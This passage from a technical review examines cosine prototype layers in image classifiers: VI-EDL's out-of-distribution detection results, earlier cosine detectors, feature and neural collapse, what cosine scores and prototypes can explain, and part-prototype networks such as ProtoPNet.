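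The comparison methods also have low accuracy. An ordinary softmax network reached only 82.85% on CIFAR-10 in these experiments, whereas *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reports 95.2% for an ordinary ResNet-34, a deeper version of ResNet-18, after 200 epochs. Short training is a likely cause of the difference. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) trains ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, more than three times as long as Tang and colleagues did.

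Weak baselines may make VI-EDL's advantage look larger than it is. For example, Wei and colleagues' ordinary softmax network had an AUROC of 93.5% on house numbers, almost the same as VI-EDL's 93.62%, although its FPR95 was much worse (50.3% compared with 19.11%).

Detection depends little on β, the weight of the penalty. Tang and colleagues varied it from 0.002 to 0.6 and tested each version on house numbers. FPR95 was lower than that of the three EDL baselines at every value, and AUROC was higher in most cases, so not knowing which β they used matters less for detection than for calibration. They have released their code, but there seems to be no independent replication yet.

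### Earlier cosine detectors

Researchers were using cosine scores to detect unfamiliar images years before VI-EDL. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) replaced the output layer with a softmax over scaled cosines and used the largest cosine as the detection score. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 94.4% to 99.5% in one network and from 90.3% to 99.1% in another. Both networks have more layers than ResNet-18 and trained for 200 to 300 epochs, so the figures are not directly comparable with VI-EDL's, but they show that a cosine layer can detect house numbers almost perfectly without a Dirichlet distribution or a penalty on evidence.

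In the same experiments, the cosine layer slightly lowered accuracy, from 96.0% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.0% to 78.5% on CIFAR-100 in the larger of the two networks. In Tang and colleagues' ablation, it raised accuracy by 13 points without the penalty and 18 points with it, most likely because the linear version trained badly under their loss and schedule. This may also explain part of the improvement in detection.

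Techapanurak and colleagues also found that detection depends heavily on the scale that multiplies the cosines during training. Their network predicts a separate scale for each image from that image's feature vector. They compared this with fixed scales, using TinyImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar inputs. The table shows AUROC in per cent. The ordinary softmax network scored 89.22 and 76.59.

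| Scale during training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 94.09 | 82.76 |
| 32 | 96.53 | 89.02 |
| 64 | 87.06 | 95.66 |
| 128 | 62.02 | 94.82 |
| Predicted for each image | 95.16 | 91.30 |
| Predicted, with no weight decay on the output layer | 97.66 | 95.84 |

The detection score in every row is the largest unscaled cosine, so the scale can affect the result only by changing the feature vectors and prototypes the network learns. At a scale of 128, the CIFAR-10 network did far worse than ordinary softmax. VI-EDL also uses a single scale for all images, but with a different loss.

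Hsu and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time. They divide a similarity score for each class by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the feature vector, and then apply softmax. They compared three similarity measures, the linear score, the negative squared distance and the cosine. All three improved detection for networks trained on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100, the linear version failed without extra regularisation. Distance and cosine worked best as the number of classes grew, and cosine was the most robust overall. For a CIFAR-10 network, cosine combined with a small adjustment to each image before scoring raised the AUROC on house numbers from 88.1% to 98.8%.

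When Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 kinds of object from the DomainNet dataset, the cosine method was better at detecting new styles of picture than new kinds of object. On photographs of other objects, it had an AUROC of 69.8%, below the 75.1% of plain softmax. On sketches of the familiar objects, its AUROC was 84.5%, compared with 75.5% for softmax, and on quick doodles of them it reached 96.9%.

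Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, found better results for new classes. They trained networks on 20 dog breeds and tested them on five others. When the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the cosine layer's AUROC was 94.1%, against 88.7% for softmax. Without pre-training, the figures were 68.8% and 61.1%, so pre-training made a much bigger difference than the output layer. But ImageNet contains some of the same dog breeds, so the five test breeds may not have been entirely new to the pre-trained networks.

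Results also vary between research groups. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested Hsu and colleagues' cosine method on a network trained on CIFAR-100. Its average AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets was 70.97%, compared with 75.27% for softmax. On images of house numbers its AUROC was 84.03%, whereas Hsu and colleagues had reported 95.9% for CIFAR-100. Different networks and settings may explain the gap, but the gap is still a reason for caution about VI-EDL's numbers, which come from a single group.

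### Is feature length noise or information?

Tang and colleagues defend ignoring feature length by arguing that unfamiliar or distorted images activate the network's filters too strongly, producing long feature vectors that inflate a linear layer's evidence.

The paper's direct support is a comparison of three images: one from CIFAR-10, one of a blood cell and one of a tissue sample. The feature vectors of the two medical images had more widely spread values, including more very large ones. But the paper's experiments use the blood cell dataset as the familiar one. The comparison therefore shows that medical images can produce long feature vectors, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar images produce longer ones than familiar images in the same trained network.

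The VI-EDL paper also suggests that these long feature vectors explain why the method does worse on BloodMNIST than on CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with the method's design, because its evidence formula gives the same result whatever the vector's length. The paper cites its generalisation bound, which grows with a radius R, but the theorem defines R as the maximum length of the input, not of the feature vector.

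*FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) treats the length of an image's feature vector as a sign of confidence and uses it to improve calibration during training. It builds on label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others so that the network does not become too confident. The method adjusts the smoothing for each image by comparing the length of its feature vector with a running average. If the network appears overconfident on an image, a longer vector leads to more smoothing, and if it appears underconfident, a longer vector leads to less. The paper reports lower calibration errors than existing methods on several image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

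They measure length by adding up the absolute values in the vector, and justify this with a theorem that Park and colleagues proved in 2023. In a network whose feature values are never negative, replacing each class weight by its sign, +1 or −1, gives a "hidden classifier". It scores a class by adding the features that support it and subtracting those that count against it. This score can never exceed the sum of all the features, and it equals that sum if every active feature supports the class.

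Suppose the signs for heron are (+, +, −, +). The feature vector (3, 2, 0, 1) has a sum of 6 and a heron score of 3 + 2 − 0 + 1 = 6, so its length is a good measure of support for heron. The feature vector (1, 1, 4, 2) has a larger sum, 8, but a heron score of 1 + 1 − 4 + 2 = 0. The theorem allows this because it limits the gap between length and score only when the active features match the pattern for the class. Training encourages that match for familiar images, but an unfamiliar image may activate any combination of features, so its vector can be long even if it resembles no class.

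Both accounts can therefore be right. Feature vector length helps to detect unfamiliar images that activate few features, because their vectors are short. But an unfamiliar image that activates many features in the wrong combination has a long vector, which makes it look familiar. Bahavan and colleagues cite several studies in which vector length separated familiar from unfamiliar images. The short vectors of Ranjan and colleagues' blurry faces also fit the first case.

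In *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this question almost directly. They took networks already trained with ordinary linear layers and changed only the scoring. One version used the cosine between the feature vector and each class's weight vector, and another used the cosine between the feature vector and the mean feature vector of each class's training images. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

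| Network and familiar set | Original linear scores | Cosine to weight vectors | Cosine to class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.29 | 92.49 | 92.49 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.39 | 79.77 | 86.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.62 | 94.40 | 96.40 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.28 | 75.01 | 89.11 |

Switching to the cosine with the weight vectors helped WideResNet but hurt DenseNet, by more than five points on CIFAR-100. This step removed the biases and the lengths of both the weight vectors and the feature vector, so feature length may not account for the whole change. Class means gave the best or joint best result in every row, so the choice of vectors to compare the image with mattered more than whether the score ignored length. VI-EDL's prototypes are learned vectors, like the weight vectors here, and a developer could easily check whether class means would work better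 in a trained VI-EDL network.

These networks were trained with linear layers, where feature length affects the loss. In VI-EDL it doesn't, so training doesn't push the network to produce longer vectors for clearer images, and feature length may carry less information than in an ordinary network. The layer already computes the length to divide by it, so a developer could record it as a second warning signal and measure how well it detects unfamiliar images.

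### Feature collapse

Some unfamiliar images are hard to detect because the network gives them almost the same feature vectors as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. Training a classifier preserves the features that distinguish its own classes but does little to preserve others. If fur and pointed ears are enough to separate cats from the other classes, the network may represent a fox by those same features and place it near the cats.

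No output layer can distinguish two images with identical feature vectors, whether it uses angles, distances or lengths. A cosine layer also cannot distinguish images whose feature vectors differ only in length, though a layer that uses length might.

Ming and colleagues measured the angles between image features and class prototypes, here averages of training feature vectors, in a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary softmax training. Familiar test images were on average 24.5 degrees from their class prototype, while unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 were only about 7 degrees further from the nearest prototype. The corresponding cosines are roughly 0.91 and 0.85.

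In the earlier ten-class example, γ is 20, m is 0.4 and the other nine cosines are 0. With these settings, the unfamiliar image's cosine of 0.85 gives the leading class Softplus(20 × 0.45), or about 9 units of evidence. The Dirichlet strength S is 19 and u is 10/19, or 0.53. The familiar image in that example has a cosine of 0.9 and a u of 0.50. A less typical familiar image with a cosine of 0.8 has a u of 0.56, so it would look less familiar than the unfamiliar image.

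Changing γ and m would not solve this. As long as the other cosines are near 0, u ranks images by their best cosine, so better detection requires different feature vectors. For example, with γ at 200 and m at 0.88, cosines of 0.91 and 0.85 would give u values of 0.62 and 1.00, but every familiar image with a cosine below 0.85 would also have a u of about 1.00.

Ming and colleagues proposed a training method, CIDER, whose loss has one term that pulls images towards their class prototype and another that pushes the prototypes apart. They compared it with ordinary training and with a contrastive loss, which pulls together images of the same class and separates those of different classes. The table lists the average angles for familiar and unfamiliar images under each method, with the u values the example layer would give at those angles. The u values are illustrations, since none of these networks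 used VI-EDL.

| Training | Average angle between prototypes | u, familiar images | u, CIFAR-100 | u, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 67° | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive loss | 76° | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| CIDER | 88° | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

The same evidence formula gives images of house numbers a u of 0.55 with one set of feature vectors and 0.99 with another. VI-EDL may separate its classes better than ordinary softmax training, but it has no term that pushes prototypes apart, and Tang and colleagues do not report the angles between prototypes. Its FPR95 of 65.61% on CIFAR-100 indicates that many CIFAR-100 images still get as much evidence as familiar ones.

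Spreading out the prototypes also helps only partly. In Ming and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, adding a loss term that spreads them out raised the average AUROC from 85.67% to 87.67%. Most of the gain came from one of the five sets of unfamiliar images, and results on two of the others got worse.

VI-EDL also has difficulty with images that fall between classes, because u depends on total evidence. In the example layer, an image with a cosine of 0.7 to two prototypes has a lower u than an unmistakable image with a cosine of 0.9 to one. Techapanurak and colleagues' score, the largest cosine, would correctly rank the first image as less familiar, since 0.7 is less than 0.9. Ming and colleagues argue that unfamiliar images typically lie between the familiar clusters, so this case may be common. Comparing u with the largest cosine in the same trained VI-EDL network would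 show how much this difficulty matters.

More recent work gives each class several prototypes. The method in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits a prototype in two during training when its images are too spread out, and deletes prototypes that lie near the boundary with another class. On CIFAR-100, the number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168. Its AUROC averaged 93.93% over five sets of images clearly different from the training images, compared with 87.21% for CIDER and 74.62% for softmax.

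They also tested it with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, the reverse of Tang and colleagues' hardest test. Its AUROC there was 67.71%, while plain softmax scored 76.30% and beat all six other methods in the comparison.

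## What does a prototype vector stand for, and what does a cosine score say?

A cosine score can help flag unfamiliar images even if nobody knows what its prototype represents. But it can help explain a prediction only if the prototype represents something a person can recognise and that person can tell from the score how the image relates to the prototype.

### The case for reading class prototypes

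A cosine prototype layer is easier to interpret than a linear one because each class has a single reference vector, every score lies between −1 and 1, and the predicted class is always the one whose prototype is closest in direction.

A linear layer does not follow this rule. Suppose a feature vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.9 with the heron weights, which have length 1, and 0.6 with the stork weights, which have length 2. Without biases, the scores are 0.9 and 1.2, so the network predicts stork even though the feature vector is closer in direction to the heron weights.

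A developer can also rank the training images by their cosine to each prototype and show the top ones to users. If the images nearest the heron prototype all show herons standing in water, users may suspect that the network relies partly on the water.

Tang and colleagues call a prototype a "semantic anchor", which implies that it captures the meaning of its class. They also write that their variational loss "guarantees the theoretical soundness and interpretability of our model". They don't test either claim, since none of their experiments examines what the prototypes represent or whether anyone understands the scores. One figure shows how evidence for a few medical images divides among the three leading classes, but it doesn't show any prototypes.

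### Prototypes that match no image

Training adjusts the prototypes to lower the loss, and the prototypes that give the lowest loss may not resemble any real example. Suppose a network computes only two features. Typical herons have the feature vector (3, 1) and typical storks have (1, 3). The table compares two pairs of prototypes on a typical heron, with γ = 20 and m = 0.4.

| Heron and stork prototypes | Cosine to heron | Cosine to stork | Evidence for heron | Evidence for stork | Probability of heron |
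|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 1 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| (3, −1) and (−1, 3) | 0.8 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.0003 | 0.90 |

The first pair consists of the class averages, but the second fits the labels better. With β at 0.1, the second pair also has a lower full VI-EDL loss, so minimizing that loss would select it over the first.

No image can have the feature vector (3, −1), because the features of a standard ResNet-18 are never negative. The closest possible image vectors, such as (1, 0), have a cosine of 0.95 with it. Because the prototype exaggerates the difference between herons and storks, a search for the training images nearest to it would rank a heron with none of the second feature above a typical heron, whose cosine is 0.8.

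Training can also move the feature vectors. If it moved herons to (3, 0) and storks to (0, 3), each prototype could match its class average without giving the other class any evidence. A developer could check how close a trained network comes to this by computing the cosine between each prototype and the average feature vector of its class. Tang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Even a class average can mislead if the class is varied. If half of a class's images are embedded at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), a prototype midway between them has a cosine of 0.71 to every image but resembles none of them. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), which analyses gastrointestinal images, keeps several prototypes per class for this reason, and notes that this matters most when a single "abnormal" class combines different conditions.

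### Prototypes fixed before training

A network can classify well even if its prototypes contain no information about the classes. In *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks*, Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek (2019) spread one vector per class as evenly as they could over a sphere before using any training images. They then trained a ResNet-32 to turn each image's feature vector towards the fixed vector for its class.

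They compared these prototypes with word2vec vectors, which another program had learned from how people use the class names in text. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Output layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed, evenly spread prototypes | 65.0 |
| Ordinary softmax | 64.4 |
| Fixed prototypes from word2vec | 57.6 |
| Softmax over learned cosines | 55.5 |

The word2vec prototypes had the most meaning but gave lower accuracy than the evenly spread ones. Related class names have similar word vectors, and the two closest word2vec prototypes had a cosine of 0.74, compared with 0.05 for the evenly spread set. Mettes and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to confusion between classes with similar prototypes.

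One variant kept the prototypes apart but placed related classes nearer each other. This raised accuracy from 28.7% to 37.0% with five dimensions, but lowered it slightly with 100 dimensions, from 65.0% to 63.8%.

The poor result for learned cosines probably does not apply to cosine layers in general, because Techapanurak and colleagues' cosine layer performed nearly as well as an ordinary one on the same dataset.

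Because the fixed vectors are evenly spread, swapping two classes' vectors before training should give about the same accuracy. A cosine of 0.9 with a class's vector means the network has placed the image near the position reserved for that class. Everything the model has learned about the class is in the earlier layers, which determine where the image is placed.

Learned prototypes may contain more information. For example, the angle between two of them could reflect how similar their classes look. But high accuracy is not evidence of this, since prototypes without such information can also achieve it.

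### Neural collapse in ordinary classifiers

Ordinary output layers can also start to behave like prototype layers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image network on seven datasets and kept training them long after they classified almost every training image correctly. The feature vectors of each class gathered around their average. Measured from the average of all the feature vectors, the class averages approached equal lengths and an even spread of directions.

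The weight vectors of the linear output layer lined up with these class averages, and the networks increasingly predicted whichever class had the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues call this pattern neural collapse and list better interpretability among its benefits.

Even under complete collapse, a weight vector describes how a class differs from the others. In the two-feature example, the average of all the images is (2, 2), so the heron average minus this overall average is (1, −1). The heron weights would point in this direction, and a typical heron at (3, 1) would have a cosine of only 0.45 with them.

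In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for prototype-like behaviour in models that classify the rows of a table. These models receive some labelled rows and predict the labels of the others without further training. For each class, the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for the labelled rows, then assigned each remaining row to the class with the nearest average. The table shows mean accuracy over 49 datasets.

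| Model | Own output | Nearest class average |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.854 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.769 |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.523 |

In TabICLv2, the nearest-average rule came within about one point of the model's learned output layer with either cosine or straight-line distance. The rule failed badly in TabPFNv2, which behaves more like a weighted vote among individual labelled rows. So an accurate model does not necessarily work like a prototype classifier.

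Biloš and colleagues also compared the rule's probabilities and predictions with the model's, and checked whether the rule still held after an intervention that kept only the components it names. For TabICLv2, the rule met all their criteria on 43 of the 49 datasets. But they describe it as a summary of the model's input-output behaviour and do not claim that the model computes its answers this way.

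### What the cosine layer adds

A cosine prototype layer makes this approximate rule exact. TabICLv2 may predict a class other than the one with the nearest average on some rows, whereas VI-EDL always predicts the class whose prototype is closest in direction. A user can check the final step of any of its predictions from the cosines alone.

The layer might also bring the prototypes closer to the class averages. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain that ordinary training rarely reaches full collapse because the network can keep lowering the loss by changing vector lengths. They fixed the length of all feature and weight vectors at 1 and proposed two new losses, one of which compares each prototype with every image in the batch. The resulting networks reached at least 95% on the paper's measures of collapse.

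VI-EDL uses cosine scores but a different loss, and it trains for at most 30 epochs, while Papyan and colleagues trained for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10. Given these differences, their results do not show that VI-EDL's prototypes match its class averages. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) also lists conditions for collapse, including equal numbers of examples per class and labels without noise. A medical dataset with rare diseases or disputed diagnoses would not meet these conditions.

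Full collapse would also make the scores less informative. If every heron in the training set had the same feature vector, all of them would have the same cosine to the heron prototype, so the score could not show which were typical. Their cosines to all the other prototypes would also be equal, so the scores could not show that herons resemble storks more than bicycles. Scores for new images could still vary.

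### Can rescaling make a cosine arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied recommender systems, which learn vectors for users and items and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Developers often compute cosines between the same vectors afterwards, for example to find similar items.

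The problem is that different vectors can give the same dot products. If one entry of every user vector becomes ten times smaller and the matching entry of every item vector becomes ten times larger, all the predictions stay the same. A linear classifier without biases works the same way, with an image's feature vector in place of the user and the class weights in place of the items:

| Image | Heron weights | Stork weights | Scores | Cosine of image to heron | Cosine of heron to stork |
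|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| (0.2, 1) | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| (20, 1) | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.15 | −0.98 |

All three versions give the same predictions, but the heron and stork weights are unrelated in the first, almost identical in the second and nearly opposite in the third. Steck and colleagues proved that such versions score equally well on one common training objective for linear recommenders. In an extreme case, the cosine between any two different items is 0.

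Another objective, which penalises the two sets of vectors separately, does give unique cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, because different layers may have different penalties. This may help explain why Nguyen and colleagues got mixed results when they computed cosines to the weight vectors of networks trained with linear layers.

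The objection is much weaker when the network trains on the cosine itself, which Steck and colleagues suggest as one remedy. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that vectors can no longer be rescaled arbitrarily in this way if they have length 1 during training. Normalising them only after training does not help, because their directions already depend on the arbitrary scaling.

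VI-EDL computes its loss from cosines, so Bouhsine's argument applies to it. With γ at 20 and m at 0.4, going from the first row of the table to the second would cut the evidence for heron from 11 units to 0.11 and change the loss. But the loss contains only cosines between images and prototypes, so it constrains the cosine between two prototypes only indirectly. A developer should therefore be careful about using that cosine to measure how similar two classes are.

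### What does a cosine of 0.8 mean?

Training on cosines still doesn't fully determine their values in VI-EDL, because the layer also learns γ and m. With γ at 20 and m at 0.4, cosines of 0.9 and 0 give 10 and 0.0003 units of evidence. With γ at 40 and m at 0.2, cosines of 0.45 and 0 give the same amounts.

In principle, a network could halve all its cosines by adding one feature that is zero in every prototype and whose value is √3 times the feature vector's original length. This would double the vector's length without changing its dot product with any prototype, so the cosines would still rank the classes in the same order. Two networks could then give the same evidence, probabilities and u for every image, even though one had a cosine of 0.9 where the other had 0.45.

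In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) found large differences of this kind among six text encoders, which are programs that turn sentences into vectors. People had rated how similar pairs of sentences were, and Tacheny rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine of about 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. All six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations to the human ratings between 0.81 and 0.86.

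Tacheny corrected the cosines by fitting an increasing function from cosines to human ratings for each encoder. On new pairs from the same benchmark, this reduced the average gap between scores and ratings to 0.013–0.039. The corrected scores no longer matched the ratings on two datasets in which people had rated sentences under different instructions, so the correction did not produce a universal scale.

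A developer could do something similar for a cosine prototype layer by asking people how typical each image is of its class. Until then, a user can compare a cosine of 0.8 for heron with the scores for other classes or images, but cannot take it to mean "80% like a heron".

### Splitting a cosine into parts

A cosine can be split exactly into one contribution per feature:

cos(h, r_k) = Σ_i (h_i / ‖h‖) × (r_ki / ‖r_k‖)

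For the typical heron (3, 1) and the prototype (3, −1), the first feature contributes 0.9 and the second −0.1, which gives a cosine score of 0.8. This breakdown explains the score only if the user knows what the features represent, for example that the first feature is "long neck" and not just "number 217 of 512".

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, show how much the interpretation of a cosine score depends on the choice of features. They expressed 300-entry word vectors along two sets of axes. One came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and the other from independent component analysis (ICA), which makes the entries as statistically independent as possible.

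The cosine between "ultraviolet" and "light" was 0.485 with both the ICA and PCA axes. With ICA, a single axis contributed 0.296 of this, and the next largest contribution was 0.030. The researchers named the main axis "spectrum" after the words with the highest values on it. With PCA, many small contributions added up to the same total, and the axes had no clear meaning. Both breakdowns are mathematically correct, but a reader can see what the words have in common only from the ICA one.

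A developer could look for readable axes in a trained cosine prototype layer too. Rotating the feature vectors and prototypes together leaves every score unchanged. But Yamagiwa and colleagues' method also centres and rescales the vectors before the final rotation, and those steps would change the cosines the layer uses. A person would also have to name each axis by looking at images, which may have several things in common.

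### Prototypes made of named concepts

Another option is to use features that already have names. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) trains a network to score each image from 0 to 1 on each of a set of concepts that people have labelled in the training images. Each class prototype is a list of ones and zeros that records which concepts should be present. The model predicts the class whose prototype has the smallest total difference from the image's concept scores.

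They give an example with eight concepts:

| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The total distance is 1.4, and concept 7 contributes most to it, because the image seems to contain something the class should not have. This mismatch is hard to see in the cosine, which is 0.94 for the same two lists. Only concepts 1, 2, 4 and 6 add to that score. Concept 7 contributes zero and lowers the cosine only by making the image's vector longer. Without it, the cosine would be 0.98. If all the image's concept scores were halved, the network would be much less sure that the expected concepts were present. The distance would rise to 2.7, but the cosine would stay at 0.94.

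These prototypes reduce accuracy only slightly. On 200 bird species, the model was 76.0% accurate, compared with 76.5% for logistic regression on the same concept scores. On skin lesions, it was 64.8% accurate, compared with 66.3%. The distances also allow the model to abstain when no prototype is close enough, but it abstained on 53.3% of bird images, compared with 29.5% for logistic regression.

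A user can correct a wrong concept score and see whether the predicted class changes, which they couldn't do with unnamed features. But someone has to label the concepts first, and the bird dataset has 312 of them. The explanation starts from the concept scores, so it does not show why the network predicted that a concept was present. Zhang and colleagues argue that people recognise categories in a similar way, but they did not test whether people understood the explanations.

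### Common and distinctive features

Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, keep the features learned but change how the layer compares them. They build on the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 theory, in which similarity depends on what two things share and what each has that the other lacks:

similarity = θ × (common features) − α × (features only in the first) − β × (features only in the second)

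Suppose an image and a prototype share two features and each has one that the other lacks. If every feature counts as 1, θ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the similarity is 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. Unshared features have their own terms, as in the concept model. Similarity can also depend on the order of comparison, which a cosine cannot reproduce. For example, Tversky notes that people say a son resembles his father, rather than the reverse.

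In the neural network version, each feature is a learned vector, and an image or prototype has the feature if its dot product with that vector is positive. Doumbouya and colleagues replaced the output layer of a ResNet-50 with this design and tested it on bird species. When they trained only the output layer, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.9%, though the new layer also had more parameters. When they trained the whole network, the two designs were almost equally accurate, at 83.7% and 83.6%.

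A smaller network, trained on handwritten digits, stored each prototype as an image so that its contents could be seen. These images passed through the same early layers as the real digits. The Tversky prototypes looked like digits, whereas those of the linear network looked like textures. However, the two networks also differed in their number of output layers, since the linear one had three in a row and the Tversky one had a single layer.

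The recognisable prototypes were not typical digits either. The prototype for 7 had both a serif and a bar through the middle, and Doumbouya and colleagues suggest that prototypes combine the features of many possible examples. They judged the pictures themselves and did not run a user study. The learned features also have no names, so for a harder task such as bird recognition, someone would still have to work out what each of the layer's 224 features represents.

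## Do part prototypes turn the scores into a faithful explanation?

Part prototypes can show which part of an image resembled a heron, which a cosine score against a class prototype cannot do. The best-known network that uses them is ProtoPNet, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2019. Its explanations take the form "this looks like that", for example that the crest in one photograph looks like the crest in another. The arithmetic that turns these comparisons into a class score is exact and open to inspection. The pictures are less reliable, because the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's.

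### How ProtoPNet computes a score

An ordinary image network averages its last layer of features into one vector for the whole image. ProtoPNet keeps the feature map, a grid with one feature vector for each patch of the image. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) used a 7 × 7 grid with 128 numbers per patch.

The network compares every patch with every part prototype. If d is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, then

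similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite. If ε is 0.0001, identical vectors have a similarity of 9.2. A distance of 0.1 gives 4.6, and a distance of 1 gives 0.7.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity to any patch, which is called the prototype's activation. A linear layer then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these activations.

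Suppose a network distinguishes herons from storks using three part prototypes and a grid of four patches. The prototypes have no names in the network, so the names in the table are only for the reader.

| Patch | Heron crest | Heron neck | Stork bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Top right | 5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Activation (highest value) | 5 | 3 | 2 |

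If the heron weights are 1, 1 and 0 and the stork weights are 0, 0 and 2, the heron score is 5 + 3 = 8 and the stork score is 2 × 2 = 4, so the network predicts heron. The explanation shows the top right patch beside a crest from a training photograph, a match that adds 5 points, and the bottom left patch beside a neck, a match that adds 3.

A cosine prototype layer would give only one number for the heron class. ProtoPNet divides the score into separate contributions and links each one to a location in the image and a real example.

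A step called projection links each prototype to a real example. Training first adjusts the network and the prototypes together. Besides the classification penalty, the loss has a term that draws patches towards prototypes of their own class and another that keeps them away from prototypes of other classes. Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class. This changes the activations, so training then readjusts the linear layer's weights. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, regard projection as crucial to the claim that ProtoPNet is interpretable. Projection also rules out prototypes that no image could produce, like the heron vector (3, −1) in the earlier example.

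Because the network keeps only the highest similarity, a photograph with one heron crest and a photograph with five can get the same activation. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) notes that part-prototype networks cannot count parts or represent how parts relate to each other, such as a crest being above a neck.

### Cosine versions and their accuracy

Several later networks replaced distance with cosine similarity. In Deformable ProtoPNet, each prototype is a 3 × 3 arrangement of smaller patches that can shift position to follow a bird's pose. TesNet uses prototypes of length 1 and scores each patch by its dot product with them.

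PIP-Net uses each entry of a patch's feature vector as one prototype, so it has no separate prototype vectors. A softmax across the entries makes them add up to 1. The resulting scores are not exact cosines, although surveys often group PIP-Net with the cosine networks because reading off one entry is the same as taking the dot product with a vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For example, a patch with the values (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.6 for the first prototype, but its cosine with that direction is 0.83.

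*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) compares the types of similarity within one basic ProtoPNet design and includes two probabilistic kinds of prototype. The first, a Gaussian prototype, has a centre and a learned spread, so some prototypes tolerate more variation than others. The second, HyperPG, is the paper's own proposal and applies a Gaussian to the cosine. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using DenseNet-121 for birds and ResNet-50 for cars and flowers.

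| Output layer | Birds | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 75.5 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Distance (Euclidean) | 33.6 | 36.2 | 15.0 |
| Gaussian | 45.9 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Cosine | 68.7 | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| HyperPG | 70.7 | 79.0 | 87.8 |

Cosine prototypes also trained faster, in about 30 epochs, while distance-based prototypes took 200. With a vision transformer, a type of network that relates all image patches to each other, cosine prototypes reached 69.2% on birds, compared with 4.2% for Gaussian prototypes.

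The size of cosine's advantage is doubtful because the distance version did so badly. Schlinge and colleagues tuned an ordinary distance-based ProtoPNet with the same ResNet-50 and got 82.6% on the same car dataset, beating Li and colleagues' cosine result. On birds they got 70.2%, compared with 71.7% for cosine prototypes on ResNet-50. The two groups prepared their images differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest a well-tuned distance version can come close to cosine or beat it.

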